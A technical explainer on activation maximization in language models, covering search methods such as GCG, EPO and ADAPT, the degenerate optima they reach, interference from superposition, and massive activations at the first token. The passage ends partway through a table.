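# Degenerate results when searching for text that maximizes a language model's neurons and features

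## How a search finds text that makes a neuron or feature fire

Activation maximization is a technique for studying a neural network by searching for the input that gives the highest value to one chosen quantity inside it. Some papers call it feature visualization or dreaming. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, where the result is a picture, and later on language models, where the result is a short string of text. They hope the text will show what the chosen part of the model detects, and sometimes it does. Often, though, the search returns one word repeated many times, a vocabulary entry that was rare in the training data, or text whose high score comes from the unusual behaviour of the first position.

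### The quantities a researcher can maximize

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream, and it starts as the token's embedding. By the later layers, it also carries information from earlier text.

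A neuron is a single unit inside one of the layers. It has a numerical activation at each token position, and it "fires" when that number is high. Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders, which are smaller, separate networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list. Each entry in the list is a latent. The activation of latent $i$ is the $i$-th entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where the autoencoder learns the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$, and $\sigma$ leaves most entries at zero. A researcher can also pick any direction $v$ in the residual stream and use a dot product to measure how closely the stream aligns with it.

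The quantity the researcher picks is called the target and is written $f(t)$ for a prompt $t$. The target has a value at every position in the prompt, so the researcher must also choose which value to use, such as the one at the last position or the highest one at any position.

### Why write text instead of looking it up

Researchers usually find out what a target responds to by running the model over a large corpus and keeping the passages on which the target fires most strongly, called its dataset examples. This requires no optimization, and one pass over the corpus serves thousands of targets at once, so the method is efficient for large surveys. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that optimization is more efficient for studying a single neuron, because the scan takes the same compute however few targets it serves, while the compute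 needed for optimization grows with the number of targets.

The stronger reason is that a corpus holds only what people have written. If two properties nearly always occur together in it, dataset examples cannot show which one the target depends on. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made this argument for images, and it also applies to text. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, studied a neuron that helps predict the word "race" in image captions. The best match in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", with a score of 9.45. Optimization found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with a score of 13.32 (the misspelling is in the network's dictionary). This revealed a link to motorbike racing that the corpus result had missed. Thompson and colleagues examined a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open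 language model, that fires on phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Their search also found the typing error "exmaple", which a scan would find only in a very large corpus.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for searches of this kind, gives two examples from latents. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it fired on present-day celebrities, but optimized text that named famous people of the past activated it more strongly. Another latent fired mostly on the number 1, but its automatic description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, misled GPT-4o when the researchers asked it to write activating text.

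Olah and colleagues concede that optimization tends to return one extreme input, whereas a corpus can show weak, middling and strong activations side by side.

### Smooth steps in images, jumps in text

An image is an array of numbers, and a small change to those numbers gives another image. The researcher can therefore start from random noise, compute the gradient of the target with respect to the pixels (the direction in which a small change raises the target fastest), shift the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as

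$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

On its own this works badly. Olah and colleagues describe the result as a kind of optical illusion for the network, full of fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron responds to strongly. Researchers suppress these patterns with regularizers, which are extra terms or operations that favour natural-looking images. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) or blur the image at every step, which also removes genuine edges. Others jitter, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest regularizers use a second model of what real images look like. They give the most realistic pictures but make it hard to tell which parts came from the network under study. *SALVE* (2025) still uses this method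 on the latents of an image model, with a penalty on large pixel values, a total variation penalty and random transformations.

Text cannot be changed in small steps the way an image can. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that there is nothing meaningful between the words "green" and "red". Each position in a prompt holds one of tens of thousands of tokens. Trying every token is easy when the prompt is one token long, and takes about two seconds for the smallest GPT-2, according to the blog page *Language Model Features*. A twelve-token prompt has $50{,}257^{12}$ possibilities, more than $10^{56}$, which is too many to try.

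The first attempts made the input continuous and turned it back into words at the end. In the simplest version, gradient ascent changes the embeddings directly. When Poerner and colleagues tried this on a small recurrent network, the optimized embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) later compared optimized inputs with real words for 924 neurons of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron, found by trying the whole vocabulary, averaged 1.28. The researchers concluded that words use only about 3% of what a neuron is capable of, and that explaining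 single neurons through words is therefore doubtful. But no text ever puts such optimized vectors into the model, so someone who wants to know how a neuron behaves on text could conclude instead that the vectors are a poor guide.

*Language Model Features* argues against using cosine similarity because the values shrink as vectors get longer. In its own test on four GPT-2 neurons, gradient descent on the embeddings returned different tokens from a complete search of the vocabulary, which is also discouraging for the method.

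Poerner and colleagues did better with a relaxation called Gumbel-softmax. Each position holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with positive weights that sum to one. The procedure adds random noise and slowly lowers a temperature, which concentrates the weight until one token dominates. On their network, this beat corpus search. For one neuron, the best five words in the corpus, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", scored 48.4, while the optimized five, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", scored 64.5.

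The same method was unreliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten best sentences in a corpus, but could not consistently recover the starting activation. In one failed run, they changed a single word and then tried every alternative manually. The most activating word was "hands". The mixture had given "hands" almost no weight early on, and the word could not regain weight as the temperature fell. The run ended with a choice among three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. In another case, a neuron fired on "for" but barely on the words with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient did little to steer the search towards "for".

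### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Later methods keep real tokens in the prompt throughout and use the gradient only to choose which token to try next. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had already used the gradient this way to find single-character changes that fool a text classifier. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace and colleagues, 2019) and *AutoPrompt* (Shin and colleagues, 2020) then applied the idea to whole tokens.

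It starts from another way of writing a token. A one-hot vector has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the token in question and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives exactly the vector that a look-up would give, but a multiplication has a gradient and a look-up does not. One backward pass through the model therefore yields a number for every vocabulary entry at every position of the prompt. If $g$ is the gradient of the target with respect to the embedding at some position, the number for token $w$ is $e_w \cdot g$, its embedding dotted with the gradient. The estimated effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is the difference between two of these numbers:

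$$\Delta f \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot g.$$

This first-order estimate assumes that the slope at the current embedding stays constant all the way to the new one. Because $e_a$ is the same for every replacement at a given position, ranking the candidates there by $e_b \cdot g$ alone gives the same order.

One step of GCG then runs as follows.

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current prompt to get the one-hot gradient at every position.
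2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make a batch of candidate prompts. Each differs from the current prompt at one random position, where it has a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forwards on every candidate to get its true score, and keep the best.

A twelve-token prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 600,000 possible single swaps, and comparing them exactly would take a forward pass for each. Thompson and colleagues shortlist 512 tokens per position and run the model on only 32 candidates for each prompt.

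A small invented case shows what the estimate can get wrong. Suppose embeddings have just two components, $u$ and $v$, and that with the rest of the prompt fixed the target is $f = 4u - u^2 + v^2$. The current token has the embedding $(1, 1)$, so the target stands at 4. Its gradient is $(4 - 2u,\ 2v)$, which at this point is $(2, 2)$. There are three possible replacements:

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | New value |
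|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (5, 1) | +8 | −8 | −4 |
| stone | (3, 2) | +6 | +3 | 7 |
| lamp | (0, 3) | +2 | +5 | 9 |

For "river" the estimate is $(5-1,\ 1-1)\cdot(2,2) = 8$, but the curve in $u$ turns downwards long before $u$ reaches 5. With a shortlist of two, the search runs forward passes on "river" and "stone", and keeps "stone" because "river" scores lower. "Lamp" would have scored highest, but the search never tests it. The slope in $v$ is much gentler at the starting point than further out, so the estimate for "lamp" is too low to make the shortlist.

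Both errors occur in real models. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) tested the gradient estimate on 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They drew replacements from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens and recorded which ones raised the latent's activation. The improvements came almost evenly from all parts of the ranking, although the top ranks supplied more than their share of the total gain. They also sampled replacements from the model's own predictions of likely text. Many of the resulting improvements had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. So the gradient is useful for finding big gains, but it ranks many good swaps poorly.

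### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Nothing in GCG rewards text that reads like language, and its prompts are usually a jumble of word fragments, symbols and scripts. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which adds a penalty for improbable text. The penalty is the prompt's self-cross-entropy: the average surprise, in nats per token, of the prompt under a language model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it is

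$$S(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A token with a probability of one half contributes 0.69 nats to the sum, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand contributes 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of $S$. Twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large text corpus, average 3.7 nats under Pythia-12B, a perplexity of about 40. EPO maximizes

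$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, S(t),$$

so $\lambda$ is the amount of activation the search will give up to make the prompt one nat per token less surprising.

Thompson and colleagues found two prompts for the same neuron whose ranking depends on $\lambda$. "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un" produces an activation of 4.95, with a self-cross-entropy of about 4.4 nats. "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" produces an activation of 6.78, with a self-cross-entropy of about 9.6 nats. The second prompt scores higher when $\lambda = 0.1$ (5.82 against 4.51), but the first scores higher when $\lambda = 1$ (0.51 against −2.81).

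The best $\lambda$ differs from target to target and nobody knows it beforehand, so EPO runs several values at once. Thompson and colleagues used eight prompts, each with its own value of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. At every step, EPO generates 32 variants of each prompt by the GCG procedure, now taking the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty. It pools all 256 variants and, for each value of $\lambda$, keeps the one that scores best under that value. It may keep the same variant for several values. The run yields a range of prompts, from fluent ones that activate the target moderately to garbled ones that activate it strongly. GCG is the special case with a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

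Both algorithms easily get stuck on a prompt that no single token swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would. EPO therefore restarts every 30 steps. It picks a $\lambda$ at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the one prompt that scores best under it, and discards the other seven. The population's results are worse at first, but they typically surpass the old ones within about ten steps. A run of 300 steps took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

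### Degenerate optima

A search can do everything right by its own objective and still return a prompt that explains nothing. A degenerate optimum is an input that scores highly on the target for reasons that do not reveal what the target responds to in ordinary text. The main kinds are these:

- The prompt repeats one token, as when a greedy search on GPT-2 in *Language Model Features* returned "Peb Peb Peb Peb" for one neuron.
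- The prompt contains an under-trained token, a vocabulary entry that the model saw rarely or never in training and whose effect on the target may be erratic.
- The score comes from massive activations, extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream, which occur at the first position and at a few other tokens that often act as attention sinks (positions that draw much of the model's attention although their content matters little).
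- The fluency penalty has pulled the prompt towards text that is merely easy to predict, such as the generic sentences and repeated words that Graham and colleagues list among the drawbacks of cross-entropy.

A prompt can be strange without being degenerate. Thompson and colleagues found that "example f.ie." strongly activates the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B. Hardly anyone would write that, but the neuron fires on both of its parts in normal text.

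## Telling a failed search from a true maximum

A garbled prompt at the end of a search has three possible explanations. The search may have got stuck at a score far below what the target can reach. It may have reached a high score through an artifact, such as an under-trained token. Or it may have found the pattern that the target detects and left irrelevant tokens around it. The three kinds of prompt look alike because the search starts from random tokens and isn't rewarded for replacing those that don't affect the score.

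A stuck search has usually reached a local optimum, a prompt that scores better than its close variants but far below the target's maximum. Such a prompt is weak evidence about what the target detects. Researchers can recognize it by its activation ratio, which is the target's value on the optimized text divided by its value on the best dataset example. A ratio well below 1 means that the search missed something that ordinary text already contains. Cardoso and colleagues found that latents in later layers of Gemma 2 2B typically reach much higher values than latents in earlier ones, so raw activations can't replace the ratio. They also ranked each optimized prompt against the 15 best dataset examples, from 1 if it scored higher than all of them to 16 if it scored higher than none.

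Low-scoring prompts can be misleading, as with the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B. Thompson and colleagues found that almost every prompt with an activation above 5 contained a phrase to do with examples, while many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. A tidy-looking prompt with an activation of 3 could therefore have nothing to do with examples. One of their highest-scoring prompts, at 10.16, contains the right word even though it looks like a failure: "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,".

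A high score rules out a stuck search, but the prompts that achieve it may not reveal what the neuron does. For another Pythia-12B neuron, the best dataset example scored 4.6, and the search found prompts that scored higher. These included words for components ("nodal", "subsystem"), list labels ("1:", "2:") and the word "depending", but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

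The ratio also cannot distinguish an artifact from the real pattern, because both can score highly. In one example, where the target was the model's output, Graham and colleagues wanted to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" likely in its medical sense. The researchers read the outputs themselves to decide which shortcuts were informative. A shortcut can be informative if, for instance, it shows that a latent responds to particular words and not to the concept behind them.

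### How much the result depends on luck

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on the "example" neuron 60 times, each time from different random tokens. Across runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a self-cross-entropy below 5 nats per token, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Someone who ran the search only once could have missed the neuron's main pattern.

Different starting prompts explain only part of this variation. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 latents from the last three layers they studied in Gemma 2 2B, three times each from a prompt written by the model and a string of random tokens. Runs from the same prompt still ended with different activations, because GCG picks its candidates at random. The median gap between the highest and lowest was 0.20 of the best dataset activation. The model-written prompt led to a higher activation than the random one in 62%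 of comparisons. They deliberately favoured latents that are difficult for GCG, so the gap is probably smaller for a typical latent.

The obvious remedy is to run the search several times and keep the best result. If one run in three finds the pattern, the chance that at least one of six independent runs finds it is $1 - (2/3)^6$, or about 91%. The eight prompts in an EPO population don't count as independent runs, because each restart discards all but one of them and the later prompts descend from the one that remains. Cardoso and colleagues also observed that EPO quickly fills its population with small variations of a single prompt.

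At about 200 seconds a run, 60 runs of EPO take more than three hours for one neuron. But repeating the search is useful because successful runs often find different text that activates the neuron. In Thompson and colleagues' experiment, these runs showed that the neuron also fires on the Spanish word "ejemplo" and on abbreviations such as "eg".

### Why good swaps go untested

Much of the luck comes from which swaps the search happens to test. With 12 positions and 512 shortlisted tokens at each, EPO has 6,144 possible swaps for each prompt and tests 32 of them, about half of one percent. Testing so few matters because the gradient ranks swaps poorly within the shortlist, as Cardoso and colleagues' test showed. When they drew tokens from the entire vocabulary, the better-ranked regions contained more improvements. The gradient therefore helps to exclude bad parts of the vocabulary, but helps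 little in choosing among the shortlisted tokens.

*GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a method for finding glitch tokens, attributes the errors to GCG's use of tokens whose embeddings are far from the current one. GCG relies on large batches of candidates to compensate. *GlitchMiner* considers only nearby tokens, which makes the estimates more accurate. In activation maximization, however, a neuron may fire on a word and hardly respond to its nearest neighbours, as Bäuerle and Wexler saw with "for" in BERT. A local search could easily miss such a word.

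Thompson and colleagues report from informal experience that a smaller shortlist makes the search settle faster, but on much less fluent prompts. They suggest starting with a small shortlist and enlarging it as the search goes on. They also suggest averaging the gradient over several neighbouring prompts, so that the estimate depends less on the current prompt.

Even a perfect ranking of single swaps would not solve the problem of two-token words. Suppose a neuron fires on "zither", which the tokenizer splits into "z" and "ither", and the current 12-token prompt contains "old piano". The search has to replace both tokens, but it can change only one at a time. In this invented example, "old" and "piano" contribute 4 nats each to the prompt's total surprise. In "z piano", "z" contributes 8 nats and "piano" contributes 14, because "piano" hardly ever follows a stray "z". The two tokens contribute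 4 and 16 nats in "old ither", and 8 and 2 in "zither". Dividing each change in total surprise by 12 gives the change in self-cross-entropy, and the last column assumes that $\lambda = 3$.

| New text | Change in activation | Change in self-cross-entropy | Change in objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| z piano | +0.5 | +1.17 | −3.0 |
| old ither | +0.5 | +1.00 | −2.5 |
| zither | +4.0 | +0.17 | +3.5 |

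The complete word greatly improves the score, but swapping in either half first greatly lowers it. The search will nearly always find another swap that scores better than either half-word, so it almost never reaches "zither". Thompson and colleagues call this a particular weakness of single-token search with a fluency penalty. Without the penalty, each half-word in this example would slightly improve the score, and the search could reach the complete word. But if neither half affected the neuron by itself, the score would not favor choosing either one, even with $\lambda = 0$.

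One way around this is to change several tokens at once. Graham and colleagues developed two versions of EPO that occasionally do this. In EPO-Assist, a language model uses the current prompts to generate new ones, which EPO then refines. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a few random ones. A second model, LLaDA, then rewrites the rest, using the text on both sides of each gap.

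### How ADAPT searches more widely

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT around these failures. It has three main differences from GCG.

ADAPT begins with a beam search, which starts from single tokens and keeps the best few prompts at each length. It extends each prompt with tokens that the model assigns high probability. ADAPT measures the activation at the last position, so if a latent fires only on the word "foo", a search that can only add tokens at the end has to add "foo" again every time to keep its score. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt, where they can improve the context before the final word.

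After this start, ADAPT chooses between two kinds of change with equal probability. One is the gradient-guided swap from GCG. The other replaces a token with a sample from the model's own predictions, which can include good tokens that the gradient ranks poorly. Sampling needs no backward pass, so ADAPT can keep more prompts when it uses this method.

Finally, ADAPT divides its prompts into three groups that descend from separate beam searches. It reserves places for each group's best prompts and gives the remaining places to the candidates that have improved most on their group's previous best, with a cap on how many of these any one group can take. A group that starts slowly therefore survives, whereas EPO might discard all of that group's prompts at the next restart.

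Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B: ADAPT, GCG with six independent prompts, EPO, and BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients. They chose latents that vary in how often they fire, how many different tokens trigger them and how narrowly they respond within a passage. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. GCG was the best of the older methods in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead of it in the last ones. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, which helps explain why a combination does better than either.

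The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO because Cardoso and colleagues ranked the methods by activation alone, while much of EPO's search goes to fluent prompts that activate the target less. The results also cover only one model and one kind of target, latents trained on the residual stream. Within those limits, they show that many low scores from older methods were search failures, since another method found text that activated the same latent more strongly.

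### What optimized prompts are made of

Even a successful search produces a prompt that is hard to read. The most detailed studies of such prompts target the model's output rather than a neuron or feature. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find prompts that would make a model produce continuations similar to those it produces from ordinary prompts. They did this for 17 open models and a small model they trained on children's stories. The small model uses whole words as its vocabulary, which makes its optimized prompts easier to study.

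The optimized prompts used tokens that were rarer in the training data. They also used them more evenly. To measure this, the researchers divided the entropy of the token frequencies by the highest value it could have:

$$\frac{-\sum_{w} q_w \log q_w}{\log K},$$

where $q_w$ is the share of all tokens that are $w$, and $K$ is the number of different tokens. The result is 1 when every token is equally common. Ordinary text scores much lower because a few words, such as "the", account for a large part of it. In the model trained on stories, the optimized prompts scored 0.90 and the ordinary ones 0.71. In Pythia-1.4B, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. The researchers suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give the optimizer a stronger signal, but they did not test this.

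They also removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's continuations changed. Usually one token mattered far more than the rest. For an optimized version of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", removing the final full stop had an effect of 16.23, compared with 2.75 for the next most important token, "Bee". Ordinary prompts show a similar pattern, so dependence on one token is not a sign of an artifact. In the original sentence, removing the full stop had an effect of 14.80.

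Only some of the less important tokens are useless. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce an exact continuation. They could shorten 73.2% of these without changing the continuation, deleting an average of 2.6 tokens from each shortened prompt. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the remaining ones. The search has to fill every position, so some of the junk is there only because the researcher fixed the length.

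They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training data. Some tokens, which they call fillers, could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated ones but not deleted. Others were keywords with few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token could almost never be replaced or deleted.

Earlier work suggested that the junk matters more than this. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) replaced tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, which harmed optimized prompts more than ordinary ones. They concluded that even the strange tokens play an important part. The two findings are compatible, because a prompt may need some token in a filler position without needing a particular one, and the placeholder may be an unusually bad substitute. A researcher who tries only one replacement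 token could therefore mistake filler for part of the pattern.

Prompts optimized for neurons or latents may have the same composition, but this is an inference. A fixed prompt length should produce unnecessary tokens whatever the target is. The last token's special role is less certain to carry over, because that token comes directly before the continuation and so is closely connected to the output. Thompson and colleagues tested substitutions on a few of their own prompts and found that neurons in layers 2 and 3 of Pythia-12B depended mainly on tokens near the end, but one in layer 17 depended on earlier context.

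### How unrelated features can add up

A prompt can also score highly without containing either the target's pattern or an odd token. Language models represent many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for different features cannot all be perpendicular. This arrangement is called superposition. When one feature is active, it slightly raises or lowers the reading for others, an effect known as interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for a feature with direction $v$ as

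$$v\cdot h = a + \sum_i a_i\,(v\cdot v_i),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $a$ is the strength of the feature itself, and $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the strengths and directions of the other features. All the directions have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine.

Suppose the target's own feature usually has a strength of 8. Ten other features are active, each with a strength of 8 and a cosine of 0.1 with the target. Each contributes $8 \times 0.1 = 0.8$, so together they contribute 8. The target's reading is as high as if its own feature were present, although $a$ is zero.

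This seldom happens in ordinary text, because few features are active at once and some of them lower the reading. If the ten contributions had random signs, their sum would typically be about $0.8 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$. Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network can learn a negative offset that cancels such small sums. An optimizer can overcome the offset by choosing inputs whose contributions all have the same sign.

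A cosine of 0.1 is a generous assumption. Two random directions in the 5,120 dimensions of Pythia-12B's residual stream have a typical cosine of about 0.014, and at that value the search would need to activate around 70 features together. But the directions in a trained model are not random, and related features may overlap much more.

Most of the evidence for this mechanism comes from toy models and image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to store more classes than they had dimensions, and calculated from the overlaps which change to the input would fool each network most effectively. A gradient search found changes that had a cosine of 0.97 with the calculated ones for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. Gorton and Lewis found that increasing superposition in toy models generally made them easier to fool. They could not control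 superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, but versions trained to resist attacks were easier for sparse autoencoders to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

The closest evidence from a language model concerns the opposite effect. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that small changes to text switched off two interpretable latents in Gemma 2 9B. Latents can therefore be sensitive to deliberate changes in the input, but this result doesn't show that interference is the cause or that interference could switch a latent on.

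Cardoso and colleagues expect interference to matter most for prompts with low activations. Their human raters nearly always found a recognizable pattern in prompts with an activation ratio above 1, which suggests that interference alone rarely produces the highest scores. Interference more plausibly explains a prompt that reaches, say, half the activation of the best dataset example and has no visible connection to that example.

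## Why the first token and a few others carry extreme activations

At the first position of a prompt, two or three massive activations can raise a target's score on their own, whereas interference raises it through many small contributions. In most transformers, these activations are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and appear on nearly any text, so a target that takes them as input can score highly on a prompt unrelated to what it detects.

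In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave the usual definition, which counts a value as massive if its absolute size is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. Besides the first token, they found such values mostly at delimiters (punctuation marks and line breaks). McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos point out in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so these thresholds do not suit every model.

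*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports activation values of around 3,000 in the smallest GPT-2, in Pythia-410m and in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. These values occur in dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062 of Llama-3-8B and in dimensions 130, 357 and 966 of Pythia-410m. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak near 400 in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. For *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a Llama-style recipe, and its largest value was 3,818. When they switched off weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's weights small, the largest value rose to 12,275.

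The dimensions that carry the extreme values vary by chance from one training run to another. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the runs had none of their three largest dimensions in common. Once a model is trained, these dimensions stay the same from text to text, so a researcher needs to find them only once per model.

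### How the first token gets its extreme values

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which contains the neurons. In the usual design, called pre-norm, each block $F$ reads a normalized copy of the residual stream $h$ and adds its output to the original:

$$h \leftarrow h + F(\text{norm}(h)).$$

The attention block lets a position take in information from itself and earlier positions. Each of its many heads gives those positions weights that sum to one, then outputs a weighted average over them.

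The first token can see only itself. Every head therefore gives it a weight of exactly one, whatever the token is, and the averaging drops out. What remains is multiplication by a fixed matrix $M$:

$$\text{attention output at position 1} = M\,\text{norm}(h_1).$$

At the first position, the same linear map applies in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found that this map turns the vector towards one direction, $s$. At later positions, the attention weights depend on the text, and the output mixes several tokens.

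An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever points along $s$. In Llama 2 7B, its output in an affected dimension $k$ is roughly

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the normalized input and $\lambda_k$ is unusually large for a few dimensions. The square arises because this kind of block multiplies two projections of its input together, and here both projections pick out nearly the same direction. Squaring separates tokens sharply. A normalized vector with 4,096 dimensions has a length of 64. If one token's vector has a cosine of 0.5 with $s$ and another's has a cosine of 0.05, the dot products are 32 and 3.2, and their squares are 1,024 and about 10. The affected dimensions share almost the same $s$, so they become extreme together and in nearly fixed proportions.

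Mao and colleagues dispute part of this explanation. The formula assumes that the block's nonlinearity passes the relevant inputs through almost unchanged, but they found that this was approximately true in only one of six models. They trace the trigger to a single dimension of the block's input, which is dimension 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In one of their test strings of five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that dimension and an absolute value below 2 in every other dimension. The four later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894.

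To test whether this dimension was the cause, they fed the block random vectors not derived from any text. Moving the largest value into dimension 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into dimension 0 or 1742 did not. According to their analysis, the output also grows with the square of the input once the input is large. The two accounts agree that a fixed feature of the input triggers the amplification, but disagree about how narrow that feature is and what the nonlinearity contributes.

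The residual stream carries the extreme values forward. Later blocks add only small amounts in these dimensions, typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the values already there. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers, Sun and colleagues found that the feed-forward block in the seventh layer adds the extreme values and those in the last two layers remove them. The extreme values are therefore mainly a problem for targets in the long middle stretch, rather than for targets in the first few layers or those that read the stream after the cancellation.

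This sudden jump needs a feed-forward block that amplifies well. Sun and colleagues also trained a model with only attention blocks, and its extreme values built up gradually over several layers to 637.

### Which tokens are affected

Nearly any token develops massive activations in the first position. Sun and colleagues tested each vocabulary entry there, and in Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of 128,256 (99.8%) developed them. The lowest share across seven models was 98.4%, in the two Qwen2.5 models. The same tokens rarely had massive activations at later positions.

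The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings had barely moved from their random starting values, so they are under-trained tokens. A search over the whole vocabulary could put one of them first and remove the massive activation from that position. If the score averages the target over all positions, this swap alone could change the score greatly.

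Many models place a beginning-of-sequence token before the text. Because this token is always the same and cannot attend to later tokens, its vector is identical for every prompt. In a model without such a token, the first token of the prompt takes on the role. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied how much the first token's vector still depends on the input in one of these models, Qwen3-4B, using inputs from different tasks. At layer 7, the first token's values jumped to several hundred times their previous size. From there through the middle layers, its vector had nearly the same length and direction for all the inputs, so most of the difference between the first tokens was gone.

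Full stops and newlines can develop massive activations in the middle of a text. Sun and colleagues explain that normalization also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, and the embeddings of these delimiters point in almost the same direction as the vector of weights. The embeddings are therefore unusually large after normalization, and in several early-layer attention heads the delimiter attends mostly to itself, regardless of what comes before it. This puts it in nearly the same situation as the first token, so its activations are amplified in the same way. A run of one repeated token can also recreate the conditions of the first position.

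Sun and colleagues describe the delimiter route from their work on Llama and Qwen models but do not count how often it occurs in each, which seems to vary. Shi and colleagues consistently saw the massive activations at the first token in Qwen3-4B. McClendon and colleagues found that the position can change even between training runs of the same design, so they identify it in each model by looking for the largest values. A researcher can do the same by printing the largest absolute value at every position of a few ordinary passages. If the researcher assumes that only position 1 matters, the score could still come from a full stop in the prompt.

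### Why later tokens attend to them

The usual normalization in recent models rescales a vector with $d$ dimensions to a length of $\sqrt{d}$:

$$\text{norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

GPT-2 and Pythia use an older version that also subtracts the vector's mean, which has much the same effect here. The following invented example has 4,096 dimensions and leaves out the learned weights. The ordinary token has a value of 1 or −1 in every dimension. The first token is the same except for two extreme values.

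| | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
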